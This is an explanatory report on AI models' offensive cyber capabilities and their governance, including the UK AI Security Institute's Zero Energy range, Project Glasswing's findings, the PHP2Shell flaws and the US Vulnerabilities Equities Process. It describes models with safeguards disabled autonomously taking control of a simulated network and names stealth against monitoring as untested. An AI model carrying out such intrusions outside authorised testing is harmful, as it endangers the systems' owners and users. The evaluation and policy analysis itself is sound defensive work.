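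A model can have a higher rating than another but a lower August response rate. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of the advanced requests but was rated only High. Astra was more capable and was rated Critical, but at launch it would not create exploits for ordinary users. An agency seeking the most useful model for attack would look for both a high rating and a high response rate.

### The Zero Energy tests

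The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured the Astra models' capabilities on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. It published the results on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or AI systems can practise attacks. This one imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

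Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the AI Security Institute had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute stressed that it had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details for it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's systems, and it received no further help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every time.

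*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in a row leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds under these conditions. They don't prove that it never fails, because a model that succeeded nine times in ten would still have about a 28% chance of such a streak.

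Several conditions helped the models. A setup error let them reach internal systems that the institute had meant to block at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches.

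Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve them.

The tests give strong evidence about the tasks that attackers and defenders share, but only weak evidence about those specific to attackers. According to the institute, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. An engineer looking for flaws in the parts program would want the same abilities. The tests barely measured the ability to stay hidden, because nobody was watching for intruders, so a model whose activity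 is easy to detect could pass and still fail against an alert security team.

The institute believes its results support the Critical rating, particularly the condition about carrying out a new attack given only a general goal. Evidence on the other condition, which concerns zero-days in many real critical systems, comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests. In those tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

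*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reports less uniform results. Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges that used real systems, about two and a half times Sol's 34, but failed more than 60% of them.

Progress has still been very fast. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded. That simulation did contain a planted attack route.

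### Penetration-testing tools and the Wassenaar controls

Security workers had dual-use tools long before language models. Penetration testers, who attack a customer's network with permission to find its weaknesses, have used Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, since 2003. Another popular tool, Cobalt Strike, imitates what an intruder does after getting in. Its makers vet buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years.

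The pattern has continued with AI agents. In November 2026 the NCSC said organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks that used agent software originally designed for red teaming, which is testing a network by attacking it with the owner's agreement. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency partly blamed "cheap, capable open models" and that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

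Governments have tried to control some of these tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control their export under national law. The United States and Russia are members, but China is not. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls related to "intrusion software".

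Under the definition, intrusion software must avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It must also take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

This was an early attempt to separate the attacker's tasks from the shared ones, and it had the same problem as filters on AI models. Hiding from monitoring tools is mostly an attacker's task, but researchers also defeat protections and run outside instructions to prove that a flaw is serious. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to the foreign company that had to fix it. The department dropped the proposal and sought changes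 to the controls. In 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The American rules took effect only in 2022, with broad exceptions.

AI models fit these controls badly. The software controls cover products "specially designed or modified" for intrusion. Spyware fits that description, but a general model that also writes letters and invoices probably does not. GPT-5.6-Cyber, with its extra training in exploits, comes closer. Export rules also suit products sent abroad, but a foreign customer can use a model that never leaves an American data centre.

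Metasploit's exploits mostly target known flaws, so they stop working on machines with the right patches. A capable model can also look for a new flaw after every patch. However, a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut off their access, which Metasploit's makers cannot do once someone has downloaded a copy.

The biggest gap in export controls for defence agencies is that they do not cover domestic sales. An American company that supplies a model to an American agency is not exporting it, whatever the agency does with it. Controls aimed at foreigners can still affect such an agency by accident. The NSA's testing teams reportedly lost access to Mythos this way in June 2026.

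## Whether early access for defenders reduces harm

Companies cannot easily build a model that helps only defenders, so some give selected defenders a new model weeks or months before anyone else can use it. This approach lowers the total harm if attackers will get comparable models anyway, defenders with a head start find the important flaws first, and system owners install the fixes before attackers strike.

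### Whether attackers will get comparable models anyway

Claude Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its programming skill. Any company that builds a model that is better at programming will therefore tend to get one that is better at hacking too, and one company's restraint would only delay the danger. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

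A rival caught up even faster than that. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on 1 September, and Astra later completed a harder simulated attack than those Mythos completed in the spring. But OpenAI released Astra with restrictions, so its existence doesn't mean that attackers have a model that capable. The attacks that Britain's NCSC described in November relied partly on cheap open models and used no new weaknesses, which suggests that ordinary attackers, at least, were still behind. Much less is public about what foreign intelligence services have.

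The premise also takes the other companies' behaviour as given. If every developer builds such a model because it believes its rivals will do so anyway, together they bring about the situation they predicted. This is a good objection to building the models, but a weaker one to giving defenders early access once a model exists, because by then the only choice is who gets it first.

The security writer Bruce Schneier disputes that defenders had much of a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools in April, which supports the first premise but undermines the second.

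### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 other organisations: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open source software. By late May the project had about 50 partners. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

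Defenders like these can reasonably expect to find flaws before attackers do, because they have the source code, know what it is supposed to do, and have the better model for a while. They also need to fix each flaw only once, and every user can then install the repair.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

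Outsiders can't check most of the partners' total, because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to install patches. Schneier called this a request to "trust us", but publishing the details sooner would help attackers. As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, for each flaw that it discovers itself in open source software. Once the description is published, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed, though this doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

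The totals also do not show that defenders found the flaws first. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's records and counted 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Other people evidently find the same flaws, and some of those people could be attackers.

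### How many of the flaws were fixed

Anthropic gives much fuller figures for its own search of open source software than for its partners' work. Its public dashboard listed these totals for 2 November 2026, covering Mythos and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
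| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. More than half of the reports (3,225) went to maintainers without the firms' review and may include false alarms.

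Maintainers also rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but the ratings come from Anthropic's ledger.

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Garrity noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches around the end of August, so the total was growing by roughly 100 a month. At that pace, patching the other 4,458 reported flaws would take almost four years. This is a rough estimate, since some reports will need no fix and maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. The patch count is also uncertain, because Garrity could find only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger behind the dashboard.

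Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now limit progress more than finding them does. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. Meanwhile, unpatched findings are piling up, and anyone who stole the list would gain thousands of leads from the defenders' work.

Companies can often patch their own code faster than open source projects can. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the difference in speed largely to open source projects' reliance on volunteers, who have to work through a formal process of reports and deadlines.

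### Ten thousand machines

Attackers can also learn what a flaw was from the published patch, so the third premise depends on the order of several dates and the time between them. A hypothetical example shows how these dates interact.

Suppose 10,000 machines run the same program. Defenders with early access find a flaw on day 0, and the program's maker releases a patch on day 40. Administrators install it on 200 machines a day and finish on day 90. Attackers study the patch and have a working exploit on day 50. Without the patch, they would have found the flaw on day 60.

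On day 50, 8,000 machines still lack the patch. The number falls steadily to zero over the next 40 days, so it averages 4,000, and the total exposure is 4,000 × 40 = 160,000 machine-days. A machine-day is one machine going unpatched for one day while attackers have an exploit. The table changes one thing at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Machines exposed when attackers get the exploit | Total machine-days |
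|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| Defenders find the flaw 20 days sooner, and the patch comes out 20 days sooner | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| The patch takes until day 70 | 10,000 | 350,000 |
| Attackers need one day to study the patch, not ten | 9,800 | 240,100 |
| Administrators update 400 machines a day | 6,000 | 45,000 |
| No early access: defenders learn of the flaw from attacks on day 60, and the patch comes out on day 100 | 10,000 | 650,000 |

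Finding the flaw 20 days sooner doesn't reduce exposure in this example, because attackers also learn about the flaw from the patch 20 days sooner. Installing the patch twice as fast cuts exposure by almost three quarters, because fewer machines are still exposed on day 50 and those machines get the patch sooner. Delaying the patch increases exposure once it comes later than day 60, when attackers no longer need it to learn about the flaw.

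The last row is the best argument for early access, because exposure is about four times as large without the head start. But the comparison holds only if attackers would have found the flaw themselves. If they never would have, the defenders' discovery caused 160,000 machine-days of exposure that would not otherwise have occurred. On these numbers, early access reduces expected exposure only if the chance that attackers would have found the flaw is above about 25% (160,000 ÷ 650,000).

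Real attackers are often faster than the ones in the example. According to a Google estimate cited by CERT-EU, attackers first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch, though this average covers only flaws that somebody exploited. If the attackers in the example had an exploit on day 33, the total would double to 320,000. Exposure is also only a rough guide to harm, since an intruder may care about just three of the 10,000 machines.

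### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used on the servers behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers issued emergency patches for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The case tests all three premises.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that an outside audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software, so the small team of developers worked on it on and off for months.

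AI models changed that judgement. OpenAI runs a broader programme than Glasswing, on the principle that advanced tools should reach many defenders, including small teams. It committed $10 million in credits for its models and named the security firms Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). On 11 August a Calif researcher reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation. Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had a working exploit, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). OpenAI, Trail of Bits and the security firm Wiz found the same flaws in their own audits.

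Teams found the same flaws four times within months, which is good evidence that a capable attacker could have found them too. The finds are not fully independent, since at least some of the teams probably used similar models, but they still make it more likely that the chance of rediscovery was well above the 25% in the example.

The developers then spent about ten weeks on the repair, which, according to Pearlman, affected about 200 files. They gave the patch in advance to large web hosts and to companies that distribute PHP, so that these could protect many servers at once.

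News of the vulnerability began to leak on 19 October, when rumours appeared on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. The PHP Foundation said that early on 21 October the software distributor Chainguard published files containing the fix before the agreed time, which let anyone study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Trusted defenders made both mistakes. A programme with more members protects more machines but also has more people who can make such a mistake.

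The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day and released the patches on 21 October. Owners took hundreds of websites offline to update them.

Some attackers had started before the rumours and the video. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, on a decoy server set up to attract intruders. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the release.

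Most of the attempts that followed seem to have failed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors by 28 October. Two succeeded, both from the same address. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successes on decoys whose set-up made the attack easier than usual. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a real victim as of 26 October, and noted that the security firm Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that an attack on a European government agency had exploited the flaws.

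Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network connected to the US government. Given the earlier retraction, this single report needs confirmation.

Whittaker credited the advance distribution of patches with preventing many break-ins, but also thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The effects of the early patches and of this difficulty are hard to separate. Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased exploit that works reliably on ordinary servers. If that is true, a vetted firm was ahead of most attackers for at least the first week, as the argument for early access predicts. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

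The third premise is weakest over a longer period. The patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later, and at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions too old to receive one. Greig also reported the security group Cisco Talos's estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never be patched. If half of the 10,000 machines in the example were never patched, they would add 5,000 machine-days of exposure for every day they kept running, and attackers who failed in October could try again in March with a better model.

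### What tips the balance between attack and defence

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI mostly helped defenders before 2025 by letting them watch large networks and respond quickly. But *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) identifies three developments that could favour attackers, and events in 2026 have affected each differently.

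One of Withers's concerns was the cost of running the best models. A defender has to check every system it owns, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. If thorough searches are expensive, defenders may be unable to afford enough of them. The cost of computing now looks like a smaller obstacle than Withers feared, since GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the AI Security Institute's hardened network cost a median of $168. But the same imbalance has reappeared in human labour. A maintainer has to check every plausible report, while an attacker needs only one working exploit and can let the agent test it.

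Withers also worried about AI that could carry out an entire attack without people. Sophisticated operations used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which Withers thought helped explain why cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025, AI systems had only a rudimentary ability to automate such work. Fifteen months later, both Astra models completed the institute's simulated attack by themselves, against a network with no active defenders. This change clearly favours attackers, although nobody has published an equally demanding test against an alert security team.

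Unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose exploit crashes one server can try another, but a defender who installs a bad patch may have to answer for failures on every server that received it. PHP's developers hesitated in 2024 because they feared the consequences of choosing the wrong fix. Better models may write better patches, but someone will still be accountable for the decision to install them.

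Withers thought the outcome could still be changed, and argued for research that would help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic expects defenders to gain most in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before they release a program. A flaw removed before release doesn't have to be patched later on thousands of machines, and attackers have nothing to study. The company accepts that the period before then is riskier, because models will find old flaws faster than people fix them.

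### Defence agencies as recipients

Armed forces keep equipment and its software for decades, and much of it runs on isolated networks that are slow to update. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 machines belong to an army that can update only five a day, while the other 9,000 follow the original schedule. On day 50 the army still has 950 unpatched machines and needs another 190 days to finish. Its exposure is 90,250 machine-days, about 42% of the new total, although it owns a tenth of the machines.

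That figure looks worse than it is because the army's machines are isolated and most attackers can't reach them. Those who might get in, through a stolen account or a tampered update, are mainly foreign intelligence services, which are also the attackers most likely to have a new exploit early.

Advance notice would help the army only a little. If the maker gave the army the patch on day 10 and everyone else still waited until day 40, the army's exposure would fall by 29%, to 64,000 machine-days. The army would gain more by updating machines faster or by limiting what an intruder could do on an unpatched machine. Anthropic recommends that all defenders limit intruders in this way, with measures such as stricter default settings, two-factor authentication and complete logs, because these don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

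Early access to a model is more useful to an agency for software that nobody else will examine. Glasswing's search of open source projects wouldn't cover the depots' spare-parts program, because its code isn't public. The army has the code and can repair it without waiting for volunteers, as Claude Security's business customers did with their own code. It could also write its own fix for an old program that the maker no longer supports. Foreign attackers may not have the spare-parts program's code, which would give the army an advantage that PHP's developers lacked.

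The argument for early access depends on the recipient fixing the flaws it finds. The NSA reportedly got Mythos through Glasswing, and officials later said the agency was looking for weaknesses in foreign networks as well as American ones. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may keep it secret for its own operations. If the defenders in the example had done that, the owners of the 10,000 machines would have learned of the flaw only from the attacks on day 60, and their exposure would have been 650,000 machine-days, the same as with no early access.

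A government may still think it worthwhile to keep a flaw secret, because it counts information from an adversary's network as a benefit. The companies' argument concerns total harm to everyone who uses the software. Both ways of assessing secrecy lead to the same conclusion when an agency repairs its own programs, but they can differ sharply when it studies software that its own country and its adversaries both use.

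## Disclosing a flaw or keeping it for use

An agency that finds a zero-day in widely used software can tell the maker, who can issue a patch for everyone, including the agency's adversaries. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for espionage or attack, which leaves its own country exposed to anyone else who finds it.

An agency that keeps a flaw for its own use risks having its exploit stolen and used against others, as happened with EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years before it learned that someone had stolen it. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry malware used it to spread through organisations that had not installed the patch, including many English hospitals.

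Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret. In a November 2017 blog post, described in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that the government may need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". An agency that disclosed every flaw would lose one of its main ways of watching foreign intelligence services.

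### The American process step by step

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the flaw. The government created the process in 2010 but did not acknowledge it until 2014, and it barely worked for the first few years. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that, according to Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, only the NSA was reviewing its flaws at the time, and only internally.

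The current public rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. It favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
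2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
4. If they disagree, they have seven business days to settle the matter among themselves. If they fail, it goes to the Equities Review Board.
5. The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that objects to the result can take the case to the National Security Council.
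6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year, or sooner if it learns that someone else is exploiting it.

The board has members from ten departments and agencies: Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA and Cyber Command are represented as part of the Defense Department. No one from outside the government takes part, and civil liberties groups criticised this when the earlier charter became public.

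The NSA also serves as the secretariat, which passes cases to the other agencies, keeps the records and helps prepare the annual report. The role gives it no extra vote, but the NSA probably finds more flaws than most other members, so it often submits a case, argues it and keeps the file. A White House official oversees the process to guard against this overlap.

Agencies do not have to submit every flaw to the board. Under the charter, agreements with foreign governments or private companies may restrict what the government can disclose. According to Zetter, this exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, which a seller might demand so it can sell the same flaw to other customers. A classified annex contains further exceptions. The charter also excludes insecure settings and products designed without security features, because it does not define these as vulnerabilities.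 Agencies must still tell the board's chair about the flaws they exclude.

### A flaw in a shared router

Suppose an NSA analyst uses an AI model to find a flaw in a type of router. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the router's settings page take control of it without a password. About 2,000 of these routers serve US bases and 3,000 serve a foreign army. Another 50,000 serve clinics, shops and small telephone companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries.

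The charter's defensive criteria cover how widely people use a product, how likely others are to discover the flaw, and how much harm they could do with it. All of these favour telling the router's maker. But the board must also consider whether enough owners would install a patch to make up for what attackers could learn from it. Small businesses rarely update their routers, which is an argument for keeping the flaw secret, though a weak one if attackers are likely to find it anyway.

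The board then considers the flaw's value for intelligence and military operations, and whether the government has another way to get the same result. The flaw could be very valuable if the foreign army sends its orders through these routers, but keeping it would help the NSA little if the agency can already read those orders by other means.

The last criteria concern relations with industry and other countries. If customers learned that the NSA had known about the flaw for years, the router's maker might lose foreign sales and become less willing to help the government. Allies using the same router might ask why nobody warned them.

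The charter has no formula for weighing these criteria. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to gauge the risk from many flaws in its own code, because other companies build that code into their products. In the router case, disclosure seems the better choice unless the NSA has no other access to the army's traffic and expects to need it soon.

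As a compromise, the board can limit how agencies use a flaw, or it can warn selected organisations without telling the maker. For example, the US bases could block outside access to the settings page, which would protect their 2,000 routers but leave the clinics, shops and telephone companies exposed.

### What has changed since 2017

No revised charter is public, but Congress has put some reporting duties into law. Since 2019, Title 50 of the U.S. Code has required a classified annual report to the intelligence committees. It must give the number of flaws submitted, the number disclosed and the number excluded from review, by category. A public appendix must give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. Any intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit must tell the committees within 30 days.

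The rest of the process is policy, so a president can change it without a vote in Congress. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zetter it was easy to imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it.

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gave the first public figures, reporting that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal 2023. These included ten that it had kept in earlier years. ODNI could not give the number patched because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

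The appendix does not include the number of flaws kept. Officials have previously said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process. If that share held for the 29 new cases disclosed in 2023, the board kept only about three new flaws that year. But the share may have been different in 2023, and it excludes flaws that never reached the board. An agency could also disclose hundreds of minor flaws, keep the few that matter most, and still report a disclosure rate above 90%.

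### Who controls what a supplied model finds

The router's flaw is a fact about someone else's product, so neither the NSA nor the AI company can own it as a company owns its code. The practical question is who may know about it and pass it on. No public contract settles this for classified work, but the available rules favour the agency. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic give customers ownership of the models' output. American classification rules also let officials classify information that the government produces or controls. An embedded engineer who saw the finding could be prosecuted for telling colleagues at the company without permission.

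The charter does not require the government to tell an AI company about a flaw found with its tool. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it tells the maker of the flawed product, regardless of who supplied the tool. If Google's model, running on a classified network, found a flaw in Google's own browser, Google might not learn of it unless the board chose to disclose it.

Anthropic gives a product's maker 90 days, plus another 45 if necessary, before it publishes a flaw, according to FTI Consulting's *Unintended Consequences*. That commitment covers flaws Anthropic itself reports, and it would be hard to apply to flaws found by a customer whose work Anthropic cannot see. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* calls the question of who decides on disclosure "fraught and charged" when a private company controls the model.

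The exception for outside agreements could also become more important. Suppose a contractor uses a commercial model to find 300 flaws and sells them to the NSA under a contract that forbids sharing them. The board might learn the number of flaws without ever deciding whether to disclose any.

Since July 2026 the government has had another channel for flaws found by AI, a clearinghouse that the White House launched as Gold Eagle. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had called for the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of patches. Its members include the defense secretary, the NSA's director and officials responsible for civilian security, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes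 Flight*.

Officials said that Gold Eagle would use Anthropic's Mythos, and that the volume of AI findings required a shared review before disclosure or patching (The National CIO Review's *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*). A shared review could stop several teams from reporting the same flaw to one maintainer, but it could also let the NSA see flaws before they are patched. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, pointed out that the order sets no path for getting the models' findings to defenders. The order therefore leaves unclear whether the NSA could use a flaw during the review.

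### Thousands of cases at once

The process was built to handle a small number of flaws. The 39 disclosures in 2023 come to fewer than one a week. The July issue of *Policy Pulse* reported that the research group Epoch AI counted roughly 1,500 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity across the industry in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Microsoft's September update fixed about 972 flaws, according to a post quoted by Schneier (2026).

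Suppose the NSA's agents confirm 2,000 zero-days in one weekend and submit them all on Monday. Each of the other agencies has five business days to check whether the flaws affect its work. Spending five minutes on each flaw would take 167 hours, or a full week's work for about four people in every agency, and a case like the router would need far more than five minutes.

The charter's process could handle these numbers better if the NSA recommended disclosing almost everything, because a case doesn't need to go to a board meeting when nobody objects. But the backlog would then pass to the makers, many of whom are already struggling to keep up with the flaws that AI finds.

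Large numbers of kept flaws would be harder to manage, because the board has to reconsider each one every year. If it kept 200 new flaws annually and each lasted five years, it would eventually have about 1,000 to reconsider every year. It would probably have to rely on summaries from the agencies that wanted to keep the flaws.

An agency might also avoid the process by leaving findings unconfirmed. Submitting only verified findings makes sense, but an agency could store the rest and investigate one only when it needed a way into a particular network. A rule requiring agencies to check or discard suspected flaws within a fixed time would limit this.

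Some people who know the process well want to replace parts of it. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep because AI will soon discover many more of them. The security company Rapid7 has also called for updates. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

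### The chance that a rival finds the same flaw

A secret flaw is safest to keep if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often others find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the think tank RAND studied about 200 exploits from a private collection. They estimated that outsiders would find and publicly disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 reported flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that someone else independently finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

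Small differences in the annual rate add up when an agency keeps a flaw for several years. The last row is hypothetical.

| Chance of rediscovery each year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 88% |

Both studies probably missed some rediscoveries, because a foreign intelligence service that finds a flaw and keeps it leaves no public record. Such cases should worry the board most. However, the higher estimate may be too high for an obscure military radio, which fewer researchers study than browsers and phones.

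AI probably raises these rates, as the repeated discovery of the PHP flaws suggests, but there seems to be no comparable public estimate for flaws found by recent models. Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This is limited evidence that others would find the same flaws independently, because anyone repeating a published discovery already knows there is something to find. Still, if the NSA found the router flaw with a commercial model, a rival with a similar model and a copy of the router's software could well find it too.

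Faster discovery of flaws weakens the case for keeping any particular one. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how it could leave governments with fewer usable exploits. But the same tools let an agency find replacements more easily. The agency might then be willing to disclose most flaws, or it might keep many for short periods and use them quickly before someone else finds them. An annual review would be too slow for the second approach, since the agency could find and use a flaw, and the software's maker could patch it, before the board looked at it again.

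### The British and Chinese rules

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own equities process in November 2018. The process also favours disclosure by default, and any flaw kept secret is reviewed at least once a year. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC consider each case first, and a more senior board takes those they can't agree on. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the process.

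This gives Britain's main cyber defence body more formal influence than any single defensive agency has in the American process. However, the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the decision stays largely within one organisation, while the American board includes departments such as Commerce and Treasury. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how the process works. Britain makes exceptions, including for flaws that an ally has already assessed under a similar process and flaws in software that its maker no longer supports.

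China's 2021 rules require companies to tell the government about flaws in their products, whereas the American and British processes govern what officials do with flaws the government already knows about. In China, a maker must report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, often before a patch exists. The Chinese rules also encourage independent researchers to report flaws, and forbid them to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

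Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shared these reports with bodies that included part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The service could therefore use the flaws in attacks, though the finding doesn't prove that it does. China has published no equivalent of the American charter to show how officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. In 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, which had reported a serious flaw in the program Log4j to the American foundation behind it but had not promptly told the ministry.

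European Union rules are narrower. Since September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. The duty does not cover flaws that nobody has exploited.

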